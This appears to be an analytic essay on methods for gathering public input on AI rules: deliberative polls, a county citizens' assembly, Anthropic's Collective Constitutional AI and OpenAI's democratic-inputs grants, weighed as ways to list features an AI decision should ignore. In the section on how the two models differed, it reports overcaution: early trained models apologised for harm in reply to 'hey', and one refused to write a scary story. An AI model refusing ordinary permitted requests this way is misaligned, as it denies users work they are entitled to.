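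Participants discussed 19 proposals. They preferred agents that let users choose what to store in memory over agents that remember by default, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports support for human-like agents that respond to emotional cues and for agents tailored to a culture or region.

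After discussion, fewer people agreed that proactive agents are intrusive, and more agreed that AI helps people become creative. Fewer also agreed that AI will make people feel less lonely, whereas in the 2023 forum, agreement with nearly the same statement rose by 6 to 11 points in Germany, Spain and the United States. The two results don't contradict each other, since they came from different countries a year apart, but they suggest that considered judgment may vary with who is deliberating and when.

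In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The forum involved 503 people from the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the outsiders who vetted the briefing, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions. Some of those who checked the briefing for balance also presented arguments to participants when answering their questions as experts.

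Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive or low-risk tasks, and wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising anything. The lab's summary gives no percentages for these views, so it is hard to tell how much the discussion changed them. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, announced a 2026 round with more companies and a wider range of questions.

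A survey produced a similar result about approval. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that also helped vet the Forum's briefing, asked more than a thousand people in many countries how AI should behave when the stakes are high. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred systems that ask permission first, even if that makes them slower. The two exercises weren't fully independent, because the survey's findings fed into the Forum. Still, a survey seems to have been enough to answer this question.

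Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants wanted agents to adapt to a user's culture, but to ask about it rather than infer it from location or language. This comes close to a relevance judgment because it in effect rejects location as a proxy for culture. An auditor could turn it into an invariance test by sending an agent the same request from two places. If neither user has stated a preference, the agent should treat them alike.

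### Snohomish County's assembly

Snohomish County, which has more than 870,000 residents and is part of the Seattle metropolitan area, held a citizens' assembly on AI in May and June 2026. Journalists had reported that local officials in Washington state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. County councillors backed an assembly to advise them on how the county should use AI, if at all. Civic Genius, a non-profit, organised the assembly with money from five foundations.

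The organisers posted 15,000 letters, using the voter file and tax records. To reach people without a permanent address, they delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers. They chose 40 residents to reflect the county's population. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article sponsored by a company whose chief executive spoke at the assembly, reports that 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final stage. Each member received $500 for about 40 hours' work.

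On the first weekend, members heard from experts and went through a list of the AI tools the county already had, including one that suggests questions for emergency call handlers to ask. On the second, they acted out scenarios, such as reporting a heart attack to an automated phone operator that failed to recognize the urgency. They then wrote proposals and stuck them on the walls for others to comment on. On the third weekend, they edited the proposals and voted anonymously by phone. A proposal needed 80 percent to pass, and 35 did. The final report also listed other proposals that won more than half the votes as having "broad support".

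The assembly recommended that humans always make the final decision, that the county tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, and that staff disclose when they have used AI to answer an email. It also asked for an oversight board that includes members of the public. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes a proposal that narrowly failed with 79 percent of the vote. It called for the county to use AI as a tool for employees, not as a replacement for whole departments or types of job. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported the proposal, and it would have passed with one more vote.

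Some members said they had changed their minds, and not all in the same direction. One had arrived hoping to stop the county using AI altogether and came to accept it for services such as translation. A software engineer who used AI every day began to give more weight to its social effects. These accounts are plausible, but without before-and-after questionnaires and a control group, they can't show how common such changes were or what caused them.

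Several members objected to how the organisers handled the agenda. One complained that facilitators kept steering the discussion away from the environmental cost of data centres. The director of Civic Genius replied that they had to concentrate on what the county directly controls. A few members wrote their own environmental recommendations anyway, and the facilitators eventually agreed to append them to the report. Others asked why no county employees had spoken. The county said it had kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although a councillor who had sponsored the assembly would have liked them there.

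### Which format suits a list of features

In a deliberative poll on the hospital bed, several hundred people would say, before and after discussion, whether age should affect the decision when both patients have the same chance of survival. They would answer the same question about income, parenthood and every other feature under consideration. The auditor would then know what percentage of participants think each feature should count, and could add the features that nearly everyone rejects to the list and see which ones remain disputed. The control group would show whether the discussion had changed participants' answers.

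An assembly would produce written recommendations, in which members could add a feature that the organisers had overlooked, as the environmental group in Snohomish added a subject. They could also attach conditions, for example that age may count only when the file doesn't include the chance of survival. Participants in a deliberative poll can discuss such additions and conditions, but the questionnaire may give them no way to record them.

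But recommendations that have to win over a large majority tend to become vague, and an invariance test needs specific answers. The only recommendation to win every vote in Snohomish was that the county should use AI only when it is "the best solution", after considering the scale of the problem and matters such as accuracy and accountability. Supporters and opponents of almost any system could accept that. When one group proposed that the county should drop a system with an error rate above 15 percent, others thought the limit should be nearer 5.

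An assembly of 29 is also too small to show reliably how many people in the county would agree. Its margin of error would be about 18 percentage points, compared with 5 for a sample the size of each national group in Meta's 2023 forum. The assembly can still produce a good list if its members have good reasons for it.

A deliberative poll therefore looks like the better way to decide what goes on the list, provided someone else has suggested the candidate items. An assembly or jury could suggest them and also draft the conditions. An open-ended survey like Chan and colleagues' would be cheaper, and the 30 features theirs produced could have gone straight into a deliberative poll.

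None of the AI forums set out to produce such a list. Meta and its partners asked how products should behave, and Snohomish County asked for policy. Stanford's lab came closer in October 2025 with *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which covered a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people. But it dealt with how to regulate the algorithms, not which facts about a person they may use.

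This limits what an auditor can learn from the results, because people's minds may be unusually easy to change on AI policy. The director of Civic Genius thought it was a good topic for an assembly because the political parties hadn't taken clear positions and people didn't have "calcified views". Many people do have settled views about whether a hospital should favour the young, or whether a judge should care who a defendant's friends are.

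## The case for a collectively written constitution: Anthropic's experiment

A deliberative poll can only measure opinion on the proposals in its questionnaire. With a collectively written constitution, participants write the proposals and vote on one another's. The organisers keep those that win support from groups that otherwise disagree, and a developer trains a model on the resulting constitution.

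Supporters argue that this gives the public more control than answering someone else's questions. Every participant can propose rules and vote on them, and thousands can take part because they don't have to meet in person. Requiring support from every group stops a majority from outvoting a minority. The finished rules are in plain language, which Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, presented as a gain in transparency. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) add in *Collective Constitutional AI* that people who disagree about the rules may still accept the outcome of a fair process.

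In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already had a method, called Constitutional AI, for training models on a set of written rules, or constitution. The model first revises its own answers to fit principles from the constitution and learns from the revised versions. Then a grader model compares pairs of answers to the same request and picks the one that fits a principle better, and further training rewards answers like the ones it picks.

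### Proposing rules and voting on them

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They also had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family in recent months, because people in unfiltered pilots had submitted confused or off-topic statements. The sample therefore probably represents Americans with an interest in AI better than Americans in general. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then, but many people have heard of a product without reading about it and discussing it.

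The participants used Polis, open-source software that governments have used for public consultations, including one on regulating Uber in Taiwan. Polis shows one short statement at a time, and the participant clicks agree, disagree or pass. Participants can add their own statements but cannot reply to anyone else's. Anthropic's version required 30 votes before anyone could add a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples of useful ones, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.

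Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per person. The published average of 34 matches the number of votes per submitted statement, not per person. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and anything that training on a constitution could not achieve, leaving 275 statements. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, acknowledges that some of these decisions were debatable. One rejected statement would have restricted access to AI for people with a criminal record. That statement comes close to a relevance judgment, since it makes a fact about a person count in a decision about them.

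### Scoring agreement across opinion groups

Polis finds groups of like-minded people by treating each participant's votes as a row of numbers, one for each statement. Principal component analysis then compresses each row into two coordinates while keeping as much of the variation in voting as possible, so people who voted alike end up close together on a map. K-means then divides the map into clusters by assigning each person to the nearest cluster centre, moving each centre to the average position of its members, and repeating these steps until the clusters stop changing.

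Anthropic's participants fell into two groups, but this is weak evidence of a divided public. Gelauff (2026) points out in *It Takes Three to Converse*, a study of 119 Polis conversations, that the software can report only two to five groups, so it would divide even people who agreed about nearly everything. The participants did agree about a lot. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart.

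Polis then gives each statement a score for *group-aware consensus*:

score = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2) × … × P(agree | last group).

Each P is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees. *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, gives the estimate as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2). The added numbers stop a few votes from producing an extreme result. If eight of ten people agree, the estimate is 0.75 instead of 0.80. A statement with no votes starts at 0.50.

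Suppose 80 percent of voters are in group A and 20 percent in group B, and they vote on two rules for the AI system that ranks patients for a hospital bed.

| Rule | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the patient's age | 90% | 50% | 82% | 0.45 |
| Ignore whether the patient has children | 70% | 72% | 70% | 0.50 |

The rule about age ranks first in an ordinary vote, but the rule about children ranks first under group-aware consensus because group B is split over age.

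Adding a third group lowers every score unless the new group agrees unanimously, because the score is multiplied by that group's agreement rate. Suppose the software splits group B in two, and 72 percent of each half still agrees with the rule about children. The score falls from 0.50 to 0.70 × 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.36, even though nobody has changed their mind. Scores therefore can't be compared between conversations with different numbers of groups.

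When groups differ in size, multiplying their agreement rates can also favour a statement that most of the larger group opposes. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, give the example of 100 voters in groups of 70 and 30, with 60 people in favour of a statement. If 60 percent of each group is in favour, the score is 0.36. If all 30 members of the small group are in favour but only 30 members of the large one, the score rises to 0.43. Remesh, another platform, uses the lowest agreement rate in any group instead, which would rank the evenly supported statement first.

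Most participants also never see most of the statements. Even if every vote had gone to a statement that survived moderation, the average participant would have voted on only 14 percent of the 275 statements. To test the effect of missing votes, Blair and colleagues used data from two French presidential elections in which more than 2,500 voters had said which candidates they approved of. They ranked the candidates by the Polis score, hid some of the votes and ranked them again. When they hid more than half of the votes at random, the ranking became noticeably less accurate. When they imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show, and kept only a small share of the votes, the new ranking tended to run in the opposite direction to the original.

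Anthropic's scores are probably more reliable than that, because its participants cast about 38 votes each. The elections had 12 and 16 candidates, so keeping 14 percent of the votes left about two per voter. Blair and colleagues propose replacing the single set of groups with many. They measure each statement's support among both the supporters and the opponents of every other statement, then average the results. This gave much steadier rankings when votes were missing. Huang and colleagues published their votes and code, so anyone could try this method on the 275 statements.

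### From 275 statements to 75 principles

The researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then took the public statements in order from the highest score until they also had 95 ideas. They matched the lengths because they were unsure whether training would work on a very different document. The cut-off fell at a score of 0.723, which a statement gets if 85 percent of each of two groups agrees with it. That cut-off came from the length of Anthropic's constitution rather than from a judgment about how much agreement a rule should need.

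Many statements also scored near the cut-off, since the median score was 0.70. The 275 statements averaged about 139 votes each. If the two groups were the same size, a score near the cut-off had a margin of error of about 0.10, so another sample of 1,002 people could easily have produced a different constitution.

Next, the researchers merged statements that made the same point and rewrote each one as an instruction for the grader model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This left 75 principles, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists alongside the 58 in the company's own constitution.

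The process was less independent of Anthropic than the phrase "public constitution" suggests. At least nine of Huang and colleagues' 21 example statements reappear in the final principles, either alone or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues thought the examples were unlikely to have materially changed the result. Participants did vote for them, and in some cases had proposed much the same thing. For instance, three statements about racism and sexism, only one of them an example, became one principle.

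Some of the principles are very vague, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities". *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested whether vague statements win more support across groups, since each group can read its own meaning into them, and found no significant link in four sets of Polis data. So the vagueness may come from how people write when asked for general rules about a chatbot, rather than from the scoring.

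The scoring removes whatever people disagree about, which is a bigger problem for an invariance test. Two of the researchers' own examples missed the cut-off. One would have put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other would have put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The finished constitution does not settle which comes first. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) criticises this kind of selection because statements with support on both sides can appear to represent the whole group when they do not.

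A list of irrelevant features made this way would probably include religion, which hardly anyone wants a hospital to consider, but it would leave out most of the disputed features. For example, respondents to Chan and colleagues' ventilator survey were fairly evenly split over dependants, so neither a rule to consider them nor a rule to ignore them would come close to 85 percent support in each group. A tester would learn that people disagree about dependants, but not how to handle the disagreement.

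### How the two models differed

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on the company's own constitution, using the same data, settings and random seeds. In the first attempts, the models were so cautious that one answered "hey" by apologising for its previous harmful responses, and the researchers had to give harmlessness less weight in training. Anthropic later said that using the same training requests for both models was probably a mistake, because some of the public principles had little bearing on those requests.

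About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one emphasized objectivity and impartiality more, though a general instruction to be impartial does not specify which features a verdict should ignore. It also put more emphasis on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

The two models performed almost identically on general tests. MMLU tests knowledge and language understanding, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. For the Elo ratings, people chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. A third model, Claude Instant 1.2, is the baseline, with a rating of 0.

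| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| "Harmfulness", Elo rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

It is unclear which model did better in the last row, because Huang and colleagues label the row "harmfulness" in their table but "harmlessness" in the text, and then treat it as evidence about helpfulness. The difference is small either way, since a 22-point gap means the higher-rated model would win about 53 percent of comparisons.

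The constitutions did change some answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public constitution explained why it was real, while the other model declined to give a view. When asked for a very scary story about death, the first model refused and the other told one. The researchers linked the refusal to a public principle that favours whichever response is "least scary", though whoever proposed it may have been worried about frightening AI rather than scary fiction.

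Huang and colleagues also compared the models' answers to opinion-survey questions with those of Americans. The model trained on the public constitution matched the Americans' answers slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because that model declined to give an opinion more often, as a model trained to be impartial might. A model can therefore follow rules the public chose while reflecting the public's opinions less closely.

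### What the bias benchmark measures

The clearest measured difference was in social bias. The model trained on the public constitution had lower bias scores on all nine dimensions of BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. Anthropic called the difference "clear but small".

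BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about short scenes. A scene might mention a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old in a phone shop, and the question might be which of them was bad with technology. The scene doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is that there is not enough information. A model that picks the 70-year-old has relied on a stereotype. Other scenes do contain the answer, which tests whether a model follows evidence that contradicts the stereotype.

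For scenes that do not contain the answer, the benchmark's standard formula is

bias = (1 − share of correct answers) × (2 × share of wrong answers that fit the stereotype − 1).

Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and 15 of its 20 wrong answers fit the stereotype. Its bias score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If it gets 90 right and three-quarters of its wrong answers still fit the stereotype, the score falls to 0.05. A model can therefore halve its score by guessing less often, even if its guesses are as stereotyped as before. The model trained on the public constitution declined to give opinions more often, so extra caution could account for some of its improvement on BBQ. Comparing how often the two models chose "not enough information" would show whether it does.

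An invariance test, by contrast, gives the system a full case file and needs no answer key. A model that never guesses who is bad with technology could still give the hospital bed to the younger patient every time. The public helped decide how the model should behave, but researchers chose the nine dimensions of bias that BBQ tests.

### Whether public input reduced the bias

Anthropic trained only one model on each constitution. Using the same random seeds makes the comparison fairer, but it does not show how much BBQ scores would vary if Anthropic repeated the training with different seeds. Without knowing that, nobody can tell whether a small difference came from the constitution or from chance. A single accidental change, such as a greater tendency to say "not enough information", could lower all nine scores together, so the fact that they all moved the same way does not rule out chance.

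The results for Claude Instant 1.2 add to the doubt. Anthropic used its own constitution for that model too, although the model had product features that make comparison harder. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased than Claude Instant on only six of the nine dimensions. On the other three, Claude Instant did at least as well as the public model, and therefore better than the experimental model trained on Anthropic's constitution. Other differences in training mattered at least as much on those three dimensions as the switch to a public constitution.

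Anthropic suggested that the emphasis on accessibility may explain why disability bias fell so much. That is plausible, but bias also fell a lot on physical appearance, which none of the 75 principles mentions. Even if the wording reduced bias, employees could have written the same words. To isolate the effect of public authorship, Anthropic would have to add a constitution written by its staff in a similar style and length, and train several models on each constitution.

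A later experiment found that models trained on different constitutions can have nearly the same BBQ scores and still behave very differently. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a small open model, each on a different constitution of ten principles. On questions where the scene gives too little information to answer, their bias scores were 0.063 and 0.061. But when given 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one version made harmful or violent suggestions in 11 percent of its responses and the other in 37 percent. Anthropic may have seen a change in BBQ scores because it used a different model and training method.

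The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) called the experiment a success but said it was more excited about the process than the model. The evidence supports that emphasis. The experiment showed that a company can train a working model on rules that members of the public proposed and voted for, with little or no loss of performance, but it did not establish that public input makes a model less biased.

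### Voting without discussion

Anthropic described the process as online deliberation. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, likewise presented the software as a way to extend deliberation beyond small groups and face-to-face meetings. But The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* calls the software a technology for "survey research", and the organisation accepts in *Criticisms of the Methodology* that people can reasonably ask whether it surveys opinion or builds consensus.

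Anthropic's experiment mostly collected opinions without deliberation. Participants had instructions and answers to frequently asked questions, but no experts to question and no briefing that set out opposing arguments. They could read other people's statements, which might have given them new ideas, but they could not ask for reasons or offer them in reply. Their contributions therefore did not amount to considered judgment in Fishkin's sense. Huang and colleagues call this kind of exercise a "wiki survey", in which respondents write the questions for one another, and suggest that real discussion could produce a more reflective result.

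Like an assembly, a wiki survey still lets participants raise subjects that the organisers overlooked. In the hospital bed example, someone might propose that the system ignore whether a patient has visitors, a feature few researchers would think to list. An open-ended survey could collect the same suggestion, but on Polis other participants could vote on it straight away.

As in OpenAI's survey, participants judged each item separately. The public constitution asks for responses as helpful as possible and also for responses least likely to cause harm. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to balance the two.

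### Later versions of the idea

The publicly written constitution remained an experiment, and Anthropic itself wrote the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Bell and colleagues have tried to improve the method by using material the public had already written, so that it could include far more people. Some of this material described the values people wanted AI systems to follow, and the rest gave their reasons for preferring one response to another. A language model turned it into possible principles, and software grouped similar ones and chose the most representative.

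In a survey, 41 of 51 people personally preferred Bell and colleagues' constitution to one that software had inferred from people's choices without their reasons. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either set. A vote on separate statements, as on Polis, may therefore miss what people think of the whole document. Bell and colleagues treat their constitution as a candidate that people still need to discuss and ratify, whereas Anthropic's process had no final vote to ratify the document.

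Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, address the loss of disputed rules in a proposal for nationally run AI models, with Denmark as the example. Citizens would propose rules and challenge existing ones, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide on them and mark each rule as *settled*, *contested* or *underdetermined*. The constitution would keep the minority version of a contested rule alongside the main one. An underdetermined rule would deliberately leave a question open until someone has to apply the rule.

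A rule would count as contested only if disagreement about it persisted after informed discussion, divided social groups and not just individuals, and concerned values rather than facts. In the hospital system, a rule about age would probably meet these conditions only once the files stated each patient's chance of survival.

Beltoft and colleagues also simulated what would happen if some citizens tried to sabotage the process. The simulation had 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers, all assumed to be honest, held half the seats, and citizens chosen by lot held the rest. Honest members voted against a harmful rule 85 percent of the time, while hostile members voted for it 95 percent of the time. A run succeeded if at least 90 percent of the rules in the finished constitution were harmless.

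When hostile citizens proposed harmful rules, at least 95 percent of runs succeeded as long as no more than 55 percent of citizens were hostile. That limit was 80 percent when they flooded the committee with false claims that rules were contested, and 65 percent when they mixed the two tactics.

The developers' seats provide most of this protection. If a share c of the committee is hostile, the expected share of votes for a harmful rule is

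0.15 × (1 − c) + 0.95 × c,

which reaches one half when c is about 0.44. With half the seats reserved for honest developers, that would take a population in which about 88 percent of citizens were hostile, although individual runs can fail sooner through bad luck. With no reserved seats, 44 percent would be enough. When the researchers gave developers three-quarters of the seats, the constitution stayed almost free of harmful rules however many citizens were hostile. When developers had a quarter or less and at least three-quarters of citizens were hostile, nearly every rule that passed was harmful.

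The process is therefore secure only if the developers are trustworthy, yet one reason for consulting the public was to reduce developers' control over a model's values. The simulation also treats every rule as either harmful or harmless, and honest members usually recognise which. That is a reasonable way to model sabotage, but honest people disagree about whether parents should have priority for a hospital bed.

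## OpenAI's democratic-inputs grants and deliberation assisted by AI

In the same year as Anthropic's experiment, OpenAI paid ten outside teams to develop other ways of collecting rules from the public. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI's call for applications, offered each team $100,000 to build and test a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Teams had to involve at least 500 people and publish a report about three months after winning a grant. OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

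Each team had to answer at least one policy question, which it could take from OpenAI's list or write itself. Most of the listed questions concerned how a chatbot should behave, such as when it may give medical advice. One asked whether an AI's responses on subjects such as women's rights should change with the place or culture where people use it, which comes close to asking for a judgment about whether location is relevant. OpenAI said that the answers mattered less than better methods of reaching them, and that it did not intend the results to be binding.

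The Collective Dialogues, Energize.AI and Recursive Public teams looked for policies that opposing groups could all support. Case Law for AI Policy collected judgments on individual cases, Democratic Fine-Tuning collected values, and Generative Social Choice wrote small sets of statements to represent a range of opinion. The other four teams worked mainly on how people take part. For example, Inclusive.AI compared voting methods, and Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, tried using a chatbot to moderate discussions.

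### Policy clauses supported across parties

The Collective Dialogues team wrote guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, describe five steps, which they repeated for each subject:

1. Between 250 and 300 Americans read about the issue on Remesh, write answers to open questions and vote on one another's answers.
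2. Software predicts how each person would have voted on the answers they did not see. It then picks the answers with the most support in whichever demographic group likes them least. GPT-4 turns these into policy clauses, and the team chooses which to keep.
3. Experts revise the clauses.
4. A second panel comments on the revised policy, and the team changes it again and collects the best-supported arguments for and against it.
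5. A fresh sample of 1,000 people reads the policy and these arguments, then votes on each clause and on the whole.

Between 75 and 81 percent of the final samples supported the three policies. Support was at least 70 percent in every demographic group that Konya and colleagues examined, and at least 72 percent of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported even the vaccine guidelines. One run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000, although that figure covers only recruiting and paying participants.

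These percentages probably overstate how much agreement the process found. Voters could only accept or reject one policy, with no alternative to compare it with. Support for the policy also rose after people had gone through it clause by clause, but without a control group, the reason is unclear. A clause requiring the assistant to make clear that it is not a doctor won 81 percent support, while a clause ranking five kinds of medical evidence by trustworthiness, which is as specific as an invariance test requires, won 64 percent.

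For the hospital bed, this method would produce a list of written rules, with the level of support for each one in every group. The experts' revisions would help with proxies. A doctor could change "ignore the patient's age" to "ignore the patient's age if the file states the chance of survival", and the public could then accept or reject the new wording. Anthropic's process had neither expert revision nor a final vote. A rule about dependants would still probably disappear at step 2, as it would on Polis. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not directly handle questions that need an answer but have no consensus, and suggest that a simple vote count could replace the group-by-group score in such cases.

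### Judgments on concrete cases

People who disagree about a principle can often agree about what to do in a particular case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives this as the main reason for building standards out of cases, as courts do under common law. The Case Law team tried this approach for chatbots that answer legal questions.

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) began with 33 questions that someone might ask a chatbot, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In six online workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which facts affected the kind of response that would be appropriate. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of a question by changing one of those facts. In the last stage, members of the public see five kinds of response to each version, from a refusal to a detailed answer, and rate how appropriate and how harmful each one is.

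In one case, the owner of a mobile games company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy to follow. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether any users were children and whether the company's advertisers also collected data. GPT-4 wrote three versions of the case. In the first, the advertisers collect no data; in the second, they collect data but keep it to themselves; and in the third, they share what they collect with the company.

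Any two of these versions are nearly the pair of cases that an invariance test requires. The hospital bed example would yield pairs of patient files with the public's verdict on each file, and a tester could run an AI system on the same pairs. If people gave the same verdict whether or not a patient had children, parenthood would go on the list.

The method would need three changes first. The experts named facts that should affect the response, so someone would also have to propose facts that should not affect it. GPT-4 would have to change only the fact being tested. In the games example it reworded everything, so the company has "a wide user base" in one version and "millions of users" in another, and either phrase could affect a rating. Different verdicts may also reflect an influence that people would disown, so researchers would have to ask people whether they stood by the difference,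 as they would in a survey based on choices. Feng and colleagues give no results from the public ratings, so it is also unknown how often people would agree.

### Values and the circumstances in which each is wiser

The Democratic Fine-Tuning team thought that both rules and votes miss what people care about. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a choice and that matter to them for their own sake. "Honesty" is too broad to count as a value under this definition, but noticing how one's words could mislead somebody is specific enough.

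They tested the method on 500 Americans, chosen to match the population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. A GPT-4 interviewer asked what a good reply should take into account, pressed for examples from the person's own life, and summarised the answer on a "values card" that the person could edit. Someone who began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder" might end up with a card about helping the girl find an older person to confide in.

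Participants next read three stories written by GPT-4, each about someone who moves from one value to another, and decided whether that person had become wiser. If most people who judged a move said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second and labelled it with the circumstances. The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers found the winning values with PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages that counts indirect as well as direct support. If people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, the arrow from A to B also raises C's score.

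Klingefjord and colleagues hoped this would let expertise rise to the top without anyone choosing the experts. Among the 60 participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most commonly expressed value was "informed autonomy". It rose in the PageRank ranking as more people's judgments came in, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This illustrates the idea more than it confirms it, because it is one value on one subject and about 13 of the 60 had expressed it.

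The stories are a bigger concern. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants did not see a story arguing for the reverse, so they may have been agreeing with persuasive writing. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the method is open to bias from the model. Showing half the participants a story in which the same person moves in the opposite direction would measure how much the story itself affects their answers. If many people approved of both directions, the arrow would be weak evidence of a gain in wisdom.

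A moral graph for the hospital bed might contain a card about noticing who depends on the patient and another about treating every life as equally worth saving, with an arrow from the first to the second "when both patients have the same chance of survival". Attaching each judgment to its circumstances is useful because an entry on the list has to name the kind of verdict it covers. But the cards record only what people attend to. If no card mentions religion, a tester would have to ask participants whether they consider it irrelevant or hadn't thought of it.

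### A small set of statements that represents everyone

The Generative Social Choice team's method summarizes a large number of written opinions in a few statements, each representing an equal share of the participants, rather than looking for agreement. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) set out a procedure and proved that it represents groups proportionally, provided the language model performs its tasks perfectly.

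Suppose 100 people have written about who should get the hospital bed, and the tester wants five statements, each representing 20 people. The model looks for a statement that a group of 20 people would all rate highly. More exactly, it looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. That statement joins the set, and the 20 people who rate it highest leave the pool. The model repeats the search among the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

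The procedure guarantees that, for any group of 20 or more people and any rating r, no statement exists that all of them would rate at least r while each of them rates the statement they were given below r. To see why, suppose there were such a group, and consider the round in which its first member left the pool. The whole group was still in the pool when that round began, so the procedure could have picked the statement they preferred. It picked one whose 20th-highest rating was at least as high, so everyone who left in that round, including the group's first member, rated their statement at least r. This contradicts the assumption that everyone in the group rated theirs below r.

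In practice the model has to predict how people would rate statements they have never seen. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 0.93 points on average on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87 percent of the time.

In August 2024, after the grant period, Fish and colleagues tried the procedure on abortion policy. They used 100 Americans' opinions to write five statements, then asked 100 different people to rate them. The researchers then matched 20 people to each statement, and 84 of the 100 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When the researchers used a simpler method, giving GPT-4o all the opinions and asking it for five statements, 78 people gave theirs one of the top two ratings. With so few people, the experiment does not establish that the elaborate procedure represents people better. The guarantee is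 still a reason to prefer it, and Fish and colleagues suggest checking the result by letting participants vote on statements written by other participants, and rejecting the set if one of those reveals a shared complaint.

For the hospital bed, this method would yield five lists instead of one. Perhaps all five would rule out income, three parenthood and two age. This preserves the disputes that Polis and Collective Dialogues filter out, and shows roughly how common each position is. A tester could fail a system for responding to a feature on all five lists, and report any other sensitivity alongside the share of people who object to it. But a hospital configuring the system would still have to decide whether parenthood should count, because the method doesn't determine which list to use.

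### OpenAI's lessons and what became of the methods

OpenAI noted that people's views could change from one day to the next and that teams struggled to reach people with little internet access. Some teams also found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more supportive of how AI models behave. If people who trust AI are more willing to let it use sensitive facts, recruiting online could distort a list of irrelevant features.

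Small groups with strong opinions were another difficulty. In every Collective Dialogues session, a few people thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them. Inclusive.AI found that people considered a voting method fairer if it gave everyone an equal say and let them show how strongly they felt. OpenAI also saw a tension between reaching consensus and representing the full range of opinion, and Collective Dialogues and Generative Social Choice differ in which of these they prioritize.

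Some participants were nervous about AI helping to write policy and wanted to know when teams were using it. Rappler reported that participants in its consultations found sessions with a human moderator more engaging, meaningful and trustworthy than those with a chatbot. OpenAI's transcription software also made errors in Tagalog and other Philippine languages, some of which significantly changed a speaker's meaning and so denied that speaker an equal say.

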